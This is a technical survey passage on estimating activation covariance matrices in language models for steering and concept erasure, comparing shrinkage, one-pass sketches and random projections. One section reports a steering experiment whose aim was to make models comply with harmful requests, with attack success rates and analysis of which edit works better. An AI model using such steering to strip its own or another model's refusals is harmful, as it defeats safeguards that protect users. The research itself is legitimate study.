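The bound is almost useless here, even though an r close to 1 makes it look favorable, because an error of 1% of that one huge eigenvalue could exceed all the remaining variance. Wang and colleagues dropped activations with extreme lengths before computing their spectra. Sheng and colleagues recorded only the last token of each prompt, which also avoids the first token, but a prompt that ends in a delimiter may still have the problem.

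If these tokens are left out of the estimate, the edit should probably skip them too, because the matrix contains no information about them and the model uses them. In the Llama experiment, removing the massive activations also eliminated the model's attention sinks, meaning that heads no longer sent most of their attention to the first token.

### Tokens from one document are not independent

The bounds assume independent samples, but activations from neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens share a topic, language and style. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured this correlation as the average dot product between standardised activations a given number of tokens apart. In five open models, the sum of these correlations over all distances generally rose with depth.

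The effect on sample size can be large. For a series of n correlated values, the average is only as accurate as one from

n / (1 + 2 Σ c(τ))

independent values, where c(τ) is the correlation at distance τ. For the variance of a Gaussian series, c(τ) is squared. If the correlation were 0.9 between neighbours and shrank by that factor with each further token, 1,000 tokens would be worth about 53 independent ones for estimating the mean and 105 for the variance.

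Real activations can be worse than this example because their correlation does not fall to zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that it levelled off at long distances, at a value that was higher in deeper layers and came from the average activation of each text. Extra tokens from the same document add nothing to the sample of this shared component. With three million tokens from 3,000 documents, the component's estimated covariance would have a rank of at most 3,000, less than half of a width of 7,168. Taking ten tokens from each of 300,000 documents would give a much better sample with the same number of tokens.

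Individual directions can also differ from the average. Cagnetta and Acevedo used a sparse autoencoder to find features that stayed active over many consecutive tokens. Removing one such feature reduced the correlation within its span by 3% to 13%, whereas removing a short-lived feature changed it by at most 0.7%. Whether a request is harmful probably behaves like a persistent feature, so a safety direction would have fewer effective samples than the average direction.

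Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that up to 80% of the variance of an activation lies in the subspace spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Some of that overlap is due to chance, since 500 random directions would capture 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly across 2,304 dimensions. They also found that the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows steadily with position in the text. A covariance estimated from short prompts may therefore miss directions that appear in long conversations.

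### Heavy tails

The upper bound of Koltchinskii and Lounici also covers other distributions with light tails, in which extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian. Massive activations violate this assumption. The usual measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. A coordinate that is enormous on one token in 1,000 and small on the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000. With 100,000 independent tokens, the typical error in its estimated variance is about 10%, compared with 0.4% for a Gaussian, because the estimate depends almost entirely on about 100 tokens.

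Statisticians have designed covariance estimators for heavy-tailed data. *Estimation of the covariance structure of heavy-tailed distributions* (2017) recovers a guarantee based on effective rank if the kurtosis is bounded in every direction. *Improved covariance estimation* (2022) uses a high-dimensional version of the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, and its estimator also tolerates some corrupted data. *A Shrinkage Principle for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2016) shrinks very large data vectors before computing the covariance. When there are fewer samples than coordinates, this shrinkage can beat the ordinary sample covariance even on Gaussian data. These guarantees assume independent samples, so they don't cover correlated tokens.

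### Shrinkage and ridge regularisation

A simpler remedy is to blend the sample covariance Ŝ with a multiple of the identity. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after the economists Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, uses

(1 − ρ)Ŝ + ρmI

where m is the average sample eigenvalue and ρ is between 0 and 1. This pulls every eigenvalue towards the average, which counteracts Marchenko–Pastur spreading. The best weight is

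ρ = E / (E + D)

where E is the expected squared error of Ŝ and D is the squared distance between the true covariance and mI, both summed over all entries. The method estimates E and D from the data, so the user has nothing to tune. For a flat spectrum D is zero, so ρ is 1 and the result is exactly right. For the decaying spectrum with r = 10 and 1,000 Gaussian activations, ρ is about 2%.

The formula for E assumes independent samples with finite fourth moments. If the tokens are correlated, the method underestimates E and shrinks too little. Massive activations inflate m. If one direction accounts for 99% of the trace, m is about 100 times the average variance of the other directions, so even a small ρ can obscure the real differences among them.

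Ridge regularisation replaces the sample covariance Ŝ with Ŝ + γI, where the user chooses the constant γ, ideally by testing on held-out prompts. In LEACE, u then becomes the solution of (Ŝ + γI)u = r. A very large γ makes u parallel to the difference in means r, so the edit becomes the ordinary orthogonal projection. A very small γ leaves the sample covariance almost unchanged. Ridge requires no assumption about how the samples arose, but it treats all directions as equally plausible before seeing the data. Because γ is a variance, it also has to match the scale of the activations.

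For LEACE, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is equivalent to a ridge with γ = ρm/(1 − ρ), because rescaling u doesn't change the edit. The two methods differ only in how they set γ. Neither changes the eigenvectors, and each assigns equal variance to all the directions the sample missed. They prevent extreme values when we invert the matrix but add no information about which of those directions the model uses.

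### Difference in means against a covariance-based direction

An experiment with language models shows how badly a covariance estimate can perform when data are scarce. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) introduced HiDRA, which steers activations after mapping them into a higher-dimensional space. To check whether a covariance alone would help, they also compared two steering directions in the original space, the difference in means r and the direction given by linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA multiplies r by the inverse of the within-class covariance, so it gives the same direction as LEACE's u.

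The aim was to make models comply with harmful requests. The experiment used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find the direction and 100 other harmful requests to test it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with every token steered.

| Model | Intervention | Difference in means | LDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Add the direction | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Remove the direction | 72 | 6 |
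| Gemma-2-27B | Add the direction | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Remove the direction | 88 | 1 |

LDA did worse every time. Pham and colleagues suggest this is "likely because covariance estimation requires much more samples", but they did not test this by varying the number of prompts.

With 256 prompts and two class means, the within-class covariance has rank at most 254, while Gemma-2-27B has a width of 4,608. Pham and colleagues added a ridge of 0.0001. If that is tiny compared with the real variances, the inverse greatly magnifies any part of r outside those 254 directions. The harmful training prompts then all get almost the same score along the resulting direction, and the harmless ones all get almost the same score as each other, but a different one from the harmful prompts. Random labels could be separated just as perfectly, because there are only 256 points in 4,608 dimensions.

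The ridge γ was almost certainly too small. Pham and colleagues scaled each direction to length one, then added it with a strength of 40 on Qwen and 3,500 on Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's activations are much larger. If so, a suitable γ would differ between the models by a factor of thousands, but Pham and colleagues used the same value for both.

However, more data would not have fixed the removal test, because removing the part of h along u does not erase the concept even when the covariance is exact. In the four-point LEACE example, the difference in means r is (0, 2) and u is (−2, 2). Removing the part along u changes the difference to (1, 1), so its length falls only from 2 to 1.41. LEACE subtracts a multiple of r instead, which brings the difference to zero. The removal rows therefore reflect both too little data and a poor choice of edit. The addition rows are a fairer comparison,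 although they also use u where r would be more suitable.

### Harmful prompts are scarce, ordinary text is not

A few hundred prompts are often enough to estimate a difference in means, but not a covariance. With 128 independent prompts in each class, the typical error in the difference in means, r, is about an eighth of the distance between an activation and its class mean, regardless of the model's width.

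LEACE and MidSteer can share one covariance across concepts, so they can estimate it from ordinary text and use the labelled prompts only for r. At the 14,000 tokens a second Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, 3 million tokens take less than four minutes. Correlation between tokens might raise the requirement tenfold or more, which would still take only about an hour. The edit still erases the measured difference in means, and it now minimises the change to activations on ordinary text, which is arguably what a user wants. However, harmful prompts may vary in directions where ordinary text varies little, which would make u a less reliable measure of the concept on those prompts.

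Null-space methods need ordinary data from the token positions where they intervene. AlphaSteer acts on the last token of a prompt, where the model is about to answer, and tokens from the middle of a web page may have a different covariance. Each benign prompt therefore supplies only one activation, and 3 million activations require 3 million prompts. Benign prompts are easy to generate, so the obstacle is computing time.

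No such substitute exists for methods that need the covariance of the harmful activations themselves, such as covariance matching or a conceptor for a harmful concept. Even with 2,000 harmful prompts, Sheng and colleagues had too few for a regression in about 2,458 dimensions, so only the ridge penalty constrained the solution in at least 458 of them. Adding rewritten versions of existing prompts helps less than adding the same number of new ones. Canesse and colleagues collected 50 failures for each model and added 19 variants of each to get 1,000 harmful prompts, but the part of the activation that reflects the underlying request still has only 50 independent samples.

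## How do one-pass sketches approximate a covariance matrix?

A one-pass sketch is a small matrix that an algorithm updates with each activation, which it then discards. The best-understood method, Frequent Directions, keeps a few hundred rows of d numbers in place of a d-by-d matrix. The sketch gives an estimate of the energy in any direction, meaning the sum of the activations' squared components along it. This estimate is never too high, and a theorem limits how far it can be too low. The limit is useful when a few hundred directions hold most of the energy, but not when the energy is spread evenly.

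One exact covariance matrix fits easily on a GPU, so sketches are useful mainly when there are many matrices. Storing a separate exact matrix for each of 64 concepts at each of Kimi K3's 93 layers would take 1.2 TB in 32-bit numbers, while sketches with 256 rows each would take 44 GB.

### Exact updates, batch by batch

The simplest exact method uses the running sums of h and hhᵀ to compute

S = average of hhᵀ − μμᵀ

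Subtracting the squared mean from the average square loses precision when the mean is large compared with the spread. Suppose a coordinate has mean 1,000 and variance 0.01. Its average square is 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the computer stores 1,000,000 and the variance comes out as zero. According to *BETULA* (2020), the subtraction is safe when the squared mean is much smaller than the average square. Rounding usually makes the variance too small. The result can be negative, as *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020) warns, and then the inverse square root that LEACE uses for whitening does not exist. Massive activations are an obvious risk because they are very large and nearly constant.

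A stable method keeps the count n, the mean μ and the matrix T, which is the sum of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. To combine two groups of activations, A and B, let g = μ_B − μ_A. Then

n = n_A + n_B

μ = μ_A + (n_B/n) g

T = T_A + T_B + (n_A n_B/n) ggᵀ

and the covariance is T/n. *Power Transform Revisited* (2025) states these formulas for a single coordinate and traces them to work by Chan and colleagues in 1982. Pebay (2008), in *Formulas for robust, one-pass parallel computation of covariances and arbitrary-order statistical moments*, gives update formulas for covariances.

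Two machines can split the four activations from the first section. Machine A has (4, 4) and (2, −2), with mean (3, 1), and machine B has (−4, −4) and (−2, 2), with mean (−3, −1). Each machine's T has rows (2, 6) and (6, 18). The gap g is (−6, −2), so the last term has rows (36, 12) and (12, 4). The total has rows (40, 24) and (24, 40), and dividing by 4 gives the correct covariance, with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10).

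The same formulas add a new batch to a running estimate, with the batch as group B. A program can also add the activations one at a time, as *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation* (2024) notes, but a GPU handles a batch much faster because it can compute T_B with a single matrix multiplication. The order of merging affects rounding. If a program merges 1,024 batches one after another, the first batch goes through 1,023 rounded additions. If it merges them in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on, each batch goes through only ten. *Power Transform Revisited* recommends this tree-shaped order.

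*Accurate and consistent calculation of the mean and variance in Monte-Carlo simulations* (2022) describes two further precautions. One is to subtract the first observation from all the data, which leaves the covariance unchanged but brings the mean closer to zero. In a language model, the first token often has a massive activation, so it is safer to subtract the activation of an ordinary token. The other is Kahan summation, which stores the part that each addition rounds off and adds it back in the next addition. This doubles the memory, as switching to 64-bit numbers would. Neither precaution recovers digits already lost to rounding in the model. In BF16, for example, values just below 1,000 are rounded to multiples of 4.

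### Frequent Directions, step by step

*Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2012) adapted Frequent Directions from an algorithm that finds the most common items in a long stream using only a few counters. When the counters run out, the counting algorithm subtracts the same amount from all of them, so at least one drops to zero and can be reused for a new item. Frequent Directions does the same with perpendicular directions in place of items.

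The sketch B starts as a matrix of zeros with l rows and d columns. For each activation, the algorithm does the following:

1. Write the activation into an empty row of B.
2. If no row is empty, take the singular value decomposition of B. This gives l perpendicular rows with lengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_l and leaves the product BᵀB unchanged.
3. Subtract σ_l² from the squared length of every row, keeping the directions the same. At least the last row is now zero.
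4. Continue with the next activation.

At the end, BᵀB replaces the sum of hhᵀ, and dividing it by the number of activations gives an estimate of the second-moment matrix.

Suppose the sketch has two rows and the four activations arrive in the order below. The squared lengths are for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| New activation | Before subtraction | Amount subtracted | After subtraction |
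| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4) | 32 and 0 | 0 | 32 and 0 |
| (−4, −4) | 64 and 0 | 0 | 64 and 0 |
| (2, −2) | 64 and 8 | 8 | 56 and 0 |
| (−2, 2) | 56 and 8 | 8 | 48 and 0 |

The true totals are 64 and 16, so the sketch is too low by 16 in both directions. Dividing by 4 gives eigenvalues of 12 and 0 instead of 16 and 4.

This procedure approximates the second-moment matrix because it never subtracts the mean. To sketch the covariance instead, the program can use the merging formula. For each new batch, it subtracts the batch's own mean from the activations and adds the resulting rows to the sketch, followed by one extra row, √(n_A n_B/n) g. The outer products of all these rows with themselves sum to exactly T, so the Frequent Directions guarantee also applies to the covariance.

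### The guarantee and why it holds

Let A be the matrix whose n rows are the activations. The energy along a vector x of length one is ‖Ax‖², and the sketch's estimate of it is ‖Bx‖². Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, proved that for every x and every k smaller than l,

0 ≤ ‖Ax‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ ‖A − A_k‖_F² / (l − k)

Here A_k is the best rank-k approximation to A, and ‖·‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the tail, the energy left after removing the k strongest directions. The theorem holds for any activations in any order, so it still applies when there are correlated tokens or massive activations. It bounds only the compression error, and sampling error is additional.

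The proof bounds the energy that the algorithm subtracts. Adding a new row and taking the decomposition lose no energy, and subtraction can only lower it, so the estimate is never too high. Each round that subtracts δ from every squared length lowers the energy along any direction x by at most δ. The error in any direction is therefore at most Δ, the sum of the δ's over the whole stream.

It remains to limit Δ. Each round takes δ from l perpendicular directions at once, so the total energy falls by lδ. Over the whole stream,

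lΔ = ‖A‖_F² − ‖B‖_F²

The total energy of A is the energy in its k strongest directions plus the tail. The total energy of B is at least its energy in those same k directions, and each of them has lost at most Δ. The difference between the two totals is therefore at most the tail plus kΔ, which gives

lΔ ≤ tail + kΔ

and so Δ ≤ tail/(l − k). In the small stream, k = 1 gives a tail of 16 and a limit of 16/(2 − 1) = 16, exactly the error that occurred. Liberty (2022), in *Even Simpler Deterministic Matrix Sketching*, shortened the argument further by working with the covariance directly, in a version that adds a whole batch at a time.

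At width 7,168, the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on how fast the eigenvalues fall. The table shows the largest error the theorem allows with the best k, as a share of the largest eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalues | 256 rows | 1,024 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each 0.9 times the one before | negligible | negligible |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 2.4% | 0.43% |
| All equal | no useful limit | no useful limit |

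In the middle row, the 42nd eigenvalue is about 2.4% of the largest. A 256-row sketch could therefore miss the 42nd direction and all later ones without violating the guarantee. With 100,000 independent activations, the sampling error for this spectrum is roughly 1%, so 1,024 rows would be more than enough and 256 might be too few.

Keeping Δ as a running total often gives a tighter limit for a particular stream and requires storing only one extra number. *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this total while sketching a large matrix in a decision-making algorithm. In the two-dimensional example, adding Δ back to the squared lengths would correct the sketch perfectly, because every round subtracted the same amount from both directions. With 256 rows in 7,168 dimensions, the correction can overshoot in the directions the sketch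 keeps, and it cannot restore the directions the sketch drops.

Ghashami and colleagues proved a second guarantee that suits projectors. Projecting the activations onto the k strongest directions of the sketch leaves out at most l/(l − k) times as much energy as the best possible choice of k directions. That is at most twice as much when l = 2k and at most 10% more when l = 11k. They also showed that any method with the first guarantee needs memory proportional to l times d in the worst case, so a different algorithm could not use much less memory.

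### Speed and merging

Decomposing the sketch after every activation would be slow, so Ghashami and colleagues give it 2l rows and decompose it only when it is full. They then subtract the l-th squared length, which clears at least l + 1 rows and makes room for that many more activations before the next decomposition. With l = 256 at width 7,168, the sketch takes 14.7 MB while running and half that when finished.

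Updating the sketch takes about 27 million operations per token if the program finds the decomposition from the 512-by-512 matrix BBᵀ, compared with 103 million for the exact update. GPUs multiply large matrices more efficiently than they decompose them, so much of this advantage may disappear in practice. The finished sketch still avoids a later eigendecomposition at the full width, because decomposing its 256 rows gives the eigenvectors and eigenvalues that a conceptor needs.

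Several machines can each sketch part of the data. To merge two sketches, a program stacks their rows and subtracts once more. The merged sketch has the same guarantee as one made by a single machine from all the data. Sketches of different datasets or concepts can therefore be combined later, just as exact totals can.

### Incremental principal component analysis

Incremental principal component analysis also keeps a small set of perpendicular rows and decomposes them as new data arrive. In its simplest form, it drops the weakest direction and leaves the others at full length. Desai, Ghashami and Phillips (2015) call this method iterative SVD in *Improved Practical Matrix Sketching with Guarantees*. They found that it usually gave smaller errors than Frequent Directions for the same number of rows. This makes sense because Frequent Directions shrinks the strong directions every time it removes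 a weak one.

The simpler method has no guarantee, however, and can fail when the data changes. Suppose a two-row sketch receives (3, 0) and then 100 copies of (0, 2), one at a time. The first activation has energy 9. Each copy has energy 4, so the method drops it as the weaker direction before the next one arrives. It finishes with energies of 9 and 0, while the true values are 9 and 400. In Frequent Directions, the first three copies reduce the first direction's energy to zero, and the sketch finishes with 0 and 391. *Coresets and Sketches* (2016) explains that the subtraction protects against this kind of drift.

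Desai and colleagues built a larger version of the problem, with a stream that began with vectors from a 400-dimensional subspace and then switched to four new directions perpendicular to it. Iterative SVD with fewer than 400 rows discarded every vector that arrived after the switch. Something similar could happen if a researcher processed all the chat prompts before the code prompts. Shuffling the prompts reduces the risk, and so does using larger batches. If three copies of (0, 2) arrive in the same batch, for example, their combined energy of 12 exceeds the old direction's 9.

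The eigengap matters here too, because when the last direction kept and the first one dropped have nearly equal energy, small differences in the order of the data decide which one is kept. Frequent Directions can also confuse two such directions, but its bound on the energy error does not depend on the eigengap.

Desai and colleagues also tested a compromise that subtracts only from the weakest fraction α of the rows. With α = 0.2, it matched or beat iterative SVD. It still has a worst-case guarantee, but a weaker one, with αl in place of l in the denominator, so 256 rows have the guarantee that about 51 would otherwise have.

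### Oja's rule

Oja's rule, named after the computer scientist Erkki Oja, needs no decomposition. To find the strongest direction, it starts with a random vector w of length one and updates it with each activation:

w ← w + η(hᵀw)h

It then rescales w to length one. The user chooses the step size η. To find k directions, the algorithm updates k vectors in the same way and makes them perpendicular again. It stores kd numbers, half as many as the fast version of Frequent Directions with k rows.

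Averaged over many activations, one update multiplies the component of w along each eigenvector of the second-moment matrix by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The direction with the largest eigenvalue gradually comes to dominate w because its factor is largest, but this happens slowly when the eigengap is small. With eigenvalues 16 and 4 and η = 0.01, the factors are 1.16 and 1.04, and the second component shrinks relative to the first by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about nine updates. With eigenvalues 16 and 15.9, the same reduction takes about 1,160 updates.

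A larger η makes Oja's rule converge faster but makes w fluctuate more with each new activation. Shrinking η over time reduces this noise, but w then stops adapting to changes in the data, as it would with a constant η. The right value also depends on the scale of the activations. A token with an activation 1,000 times as long as the others produces an update up to a million times as large, so a single massive activation can overwrite everything w has accumulated. Oja's rule also finds directions without their eigenvalues. A conceptor needs both, so the program would have to estimate the eigenvalues separately by tracking the average of (hᵀw)².

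The table compares the methods at width 7,168, with 256 rows or directions.

| Method | Numbers stored | Limit on the error | User must choose | After a shift in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact covariance | 51 million | rounding only | nothing | averages old and new |
| Frequent Directions | 3.7 million | tail/(l − k) | number of rows | new directions can enter |
| Iterative SVD | 1.8 million plus a batch | none | number of rows, batch size | may ignore new directions |
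| Oja's rule | 1.8 million | depends on eigengap and step size | number of directions, step size | follows if the step size stays large enough |

Exact sums and Frequent Directions weight old and new activations equally. If only recent data matter, a program can multiply the old statistics by a factor slightly below 1 before each update. Schubert and Gertz (2018), in *Numerically Stable Parallel Computation of (Co-)Variance*, apply this kind of exponential weighting to the exact covariance. For a sketch, the program multiplies its rows by the square root of the factor.

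### Newer versions of Frequent Directions

Recent work has mostly extended Frequent Directions to new settings, such as sliding windows, which cover only the latest activations. Earlier sliding-window methods could need on the order of d³ operations per update when the allowed error was very small. *AeroSketch* (Yin, Wen et al., 2026) reduced this to about d² log d by replacing exact decompositions with randomised ones, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The gain does not apply to a sketch of the whole stream, for which ordinary Frequent Directions already has the best possible running time up to constant factors.

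Past data can also improve a sketch. In *Learning-Augmented Frequent Directions*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2025) use earlier streams to predict the important directions and reserve part of the memory for them. They split each new vector into a part inside the predicted subspace and a part outside it, then sketch the two parts separately. On all their datasets, the error was one to two orders of magnitude lower than without predictions. This approach might suit activations, because the predictions could come from an earlier run of the same model. But their error measure is an average that gives more weight to directions with more energy, so the improvement may not extend to weak directions.

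### A test on Pythia-160M

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) tested these estimators on a language model. Continual learning means training a model on one task after another without losing its ability at the earlier ones. The method tracks the directions that earlier tasks rely on and keeps new training from changing the model along them, so it needs a running estimate of a second-moment matrix.

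The test trained small add-on matrices for Pythia-160M on three kinds of text in turn. The full covariance matrix had 589,824 entries (768 squared). An 80-row Frequent Directions sketch, with 61,440 numbers, captured 0.973 of the full estimator's energy using about a tenth of the memory. The table shows how much the model's loss on the first kind of text rose after training on each of the other two, so lower is better.

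| Estimator | After the second | After the third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full matrix | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| Frequent Directions | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Oja's rule | 0.33 | 2.86 |

The model forgot less with the sketch than with the full matrix, even though the sketch is an approximation. Störk's explanation is that the full matrix was a decayed average, which gradually discounted old data, and the sketch was not. Because the two estimators differed in more than size, the result does not show that compression itself helps. Oja's rule did best at first and then diverged.

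This was a single run on a model with 160 million parameters, and it did not test steering. The memory saving may not carry over to larger models. Eighty rows are about 10% of a width of 768, and the same share of 7,168 would be about 750 rows, but the number a sketch needs depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Störk also used a Frequent Directions sketch while training Pythia-1B on six kinds of text. The loss on the first kind rose by 0.80, compared with 1.10 without protection, but that experiment did not include a full matrix for comparison.

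In a separate simulation, Störk rotated the data through a 60-dimensional space and applied the same kind of decay to a sketch of 480 numbers and the full matrix of 3,600. Over ten runs, the sketch followed the current subspace about as well as the full matrix, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.85 out of 1, respectively.

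## What do random projection and low-rank factorisation preserve?

Low-rank factorisation preserves the directions in which activations vary most and discards the rest. Random projection roughly preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them, but it adds noise that can hide a small component. Either method can therefore lose a concept that makes up little of an activation, even if the approximation looks accurate on average.

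### Randomised singular value decomposition

Frequent Directions decomposes its sketch repeatedly as activations arrive. Randomised singular value decomposition (SVD) needs only one small decomposition at the end, because it finds the main directions by multiplying the matrix by random vectors. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe the method for any large matrix. To find the k leading eigenvectors of a covariance matrix S, it works as follows:

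1. Draw a d-by-l matrix Ω of random Gaussian numbers, with l slightly larger than k.
2. Compute Y = SΩ. Multiplying by S stretches each random column most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Find perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space as Y, and call the result Q.
4. Compute the small matrix QᵀS and take its SVD. Multiplying Q by the left singular vectors gives the approximate eigenvectors of S.

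Using extra columns in Ω is called oversampling. With exactly k columns, the smaller eigenvalues can tilt Y away from a direction the user wants. Halko and colleagues found that 5 or 10 extra columns are often enough. With p extra columns, the chance that the error exceeds their limit is at most 6p⁻ᵖ, which is about 0.2% for p = 5 and less than one in a billion for p = 10.

Steps 2 and 4 each need a pass over the data. If S is already on the GPU, a pass is one matrix multiplication, which takes about 13 billion operations for 128 random vectors at width 7,168. Without S, a program can add up h(hᵀΩ) for all the activations, take the average and subtract μ(μᵀΩ). The second pass must then either rerun the model or read every activation again, which would be another 33 TB for Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking.

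### Nyström approximation in one pass

The Nyström approximation skips the second pass and builds its estimate from Y and Ω alone:

Ŝ = Y(ΩᵀY)⁺Yᵀ

*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) notes that random projection works on a stream of activations. With 128 random vectors at width 7,168, it takes about 3.7 million operations per token, compared with 103 million for the exact update.

If the only random vector is (1, 0), then for the covariance from the earlier example, with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), Y is (10, 6), ΩᵀY is 10, and Ŝ has rows (10, 6) and (6, 3.6). The second coordinate's variance is too low by 6.4, while the best rank-one approximation has an error of 4.

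Frangella, Tropp and Udell (2021), in *Randomized Nyström Preconditioning*, state that the Nyström approximation, like a Frequent Directions sketch, never overestimates the variance in any direction. *Estimating principal components of covariance matrices using the Nyström method* (2011) shows that a version based on a subset of the coordinates is biased unless it reproduces the sample covariance exactly. Frangella and colleagues prefer random vectors to sampled coordinates because the results vary less. Sampling looks especially risky for activations, where a few coordinates can be enormous. Frangella and colleagues also warn that the formula is numerically unstable as written, so their algorithm adds a tiny multiple of Ω to Y and corrects for it afterwards.

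With 2k + 1 random vectors, their limit on the expected error in spectral norm is

3λₖ₊₁ + 29.6 × tail / (k + 1)

where the tail is the sum of all the eigenvalues after the k-th. With the same number of rows, Frequent Directions has a limit of tail/(k + 1), so its guarantee is about 30 times stronger when the tail dominates. The Nyström method may still do much better than its guarantee. *Accelerating an ensemble of variational data assimilations with randomized preconditioning* (2026), which uses the method in weather-type forecasting problems, calls the known limits for a broader class of random vectors "in general pessimistic". If the user wants exactly k directions, *Fixed-Rank Approximation of a Positive-Semidefinite Matrix from Streaming Data* (2017) gives error limits for cutting the result down to that rank.

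### When the eigenvalues fall slowly

When the spectrum falls slowly, the random vectors may miss the best directions, and even the best k directions may leave out too much of the matrix.

More passes fix the first problem. Multiplying by S again increases the contrast between eigenvalues, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 8 to 1 after three multiplications. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the random vector (1, 0) with S times that vector, (10, 6), reduces the Nyström error from 6.4 to 4.2. Halko and colleagues call this power iteration. With q rounds, the method takes 2(q + 1) passes, and they recommend one or two rounds for matrices whose singular values fall slowly. With 2k random vectors, their limit on the expected error is

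(1 + 4√(2d/(k − 1)))^(1/(2q+1)) × λₖ₊₁

At width 7,168 with k = 64, the factor multiplying λₖ₊₁ is 61 without power iteration, 3.9 with one round and 2.3 with two. The table shows the resulting errors for three spectra, as a share of the largest eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalues | Variance in top 64 directions | Smallest possible rank-64 error | Limit with 2 passes | 4 passes | 6 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
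| Each 0.9 times the one before | 99.9% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 50% | 1.5% | 94% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| All equal | 0.9% | 100% | none | none | none |

The limits apply to the full rank-128 result, and truncating it to rank 64 can add another λ₆₅ to the error. In the middle row, extra passes make the directions reliable, but 64 of them still capture only half the variance. In the last row, no set of 64 directions gives a good approximation.

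If the exact covariance is already in memory, the extra passes add little computation. Four passes with 128 vectors take about 53 billion operations, compared with 3.3 trillion for a full eigendecomposition.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

A program could also project the activations themselves into m dimensions with a random matrix and work only with the shorter vectors. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any N points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a map into m dimensions that changes every squared distance between two points by at most a fraction ε, with m proportional to

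log N / ε²

The number of dimensions needed to approximately preserve the distances between points does not depend on the original width. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, explains that a suitable random matrix preserves these distances with high probability and can be drawn before seeing any data. Up to constant factors, no other map can do this with fewer dimensions for every set of points.

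The lemma's guarantee holds with high probability for a finite set of points chosen without reference to the random matrix. It does not cover every possible activation, because a linear map from 7,168 to 1,024 dimensions sends at least 6,144 independent directions to zero, and anyone who knows the matrix can calculate which ones. Preserving distances throughout a t-dimensional subspace takes a number of dimensions proportional to t log(t/ε)/ε², so projection does not reduce the dimension when t is close to d.

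The lemma also gives only a weak guarantee for inner products, which a concept detector computes. Freksen shows that the error in an inner product is at most ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, this error can be larger than the inner product itself.

For a Gaussian matrix the typical error is known. Li (2018), in *Sign-Full Random Projections*, gives the variance of the estimate for two vectors of length one with cosine ρ as

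(1 + ρ²)/m

For small ρ, the noise is therefore about the product of the lengths divided by √m, or 3.1% of that product at m = 1,024. If a concept direction has cosine 0.02 with an activation, their true inner product is 2% of the product of their lengths, so roughly one random matrix in four would give the wrong sign. Reducing the noise to half the true value would take 10,000 dimensions, more than the original 7,168.

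Dividing by the projected lengths changes the variance to about (1 − ρ²)²/m. This helps when the vectors are nearly parallel but makes almost no difference at ρ = 0.02. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) simulated projecting two vectors with cosine 0.154 to 100 dimensions. The estimates were roughly normally distributed around the true value, but their typical error, by the formula above, is almost 0.1.

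Averaging over more tokens does not remove the noise if they all go through the same projection matrix, because every token is then scored along the same wrong direction. Projecting both h and a concept direction y gives the same score as leaving h alone and replacing y with y + e, where e is a fixed error vector about 2.6 times as long as y at these dimensions.

Randomised SVD and Nyström avoid this noise because they use random vectors only to search for directions, then build the final matrix from the covariance. Projecting to more dimensions also reduces the noise but loses the memory saving. Pham and colleagues project this way in HiDRA, mapping activations up to 8,192 dimensions.

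### Adding a diagonal to the low-rank part

A low-rank covariance assigns zero variance to every direction it drops. Adding a diagonal matrix D gives those directions some variance again:

S ≈ UΛUᵀ + D

The k columns of U are the directions kept, and Λ holds their eigenvalues. *Sketching Low-Rank Plus Diagonal Matrices* (Fernandez, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of adding a diagonal with a 200-by-200 matrix of ones plus the identity. Its largest eigenvalue is 201 and the other 199 are 1. The best rank-one approximation leaves only 0.5% of the sum of squared entries unexplained, yet it sets 199 of the 200 eigenvalues to zero. A rank-one matrix plus a diagonal matrix reproduces the original exactly.

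In this example, fitting the diagonal first gives no improvement over a low-rank matrix alone. Fitting the low-rank part first nearly works with one direction, but the error is 50 times larger with 100 directions because the low-rank part absorbs variance that belongs in the diagonal. Fernandez and colleagues therefore fit both parts together. They tested their method on synthetic matrices, so it is not yet clear how much it would help with activations.

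A simpler choice for activations is to give every dropped direction the same variance γ, which does not depend on the arbitrary coordinate axes. The natural value is the average of what the low-rank part left out:

γ = (trace of S − sum of the kept eigenvalues) / (d − k)

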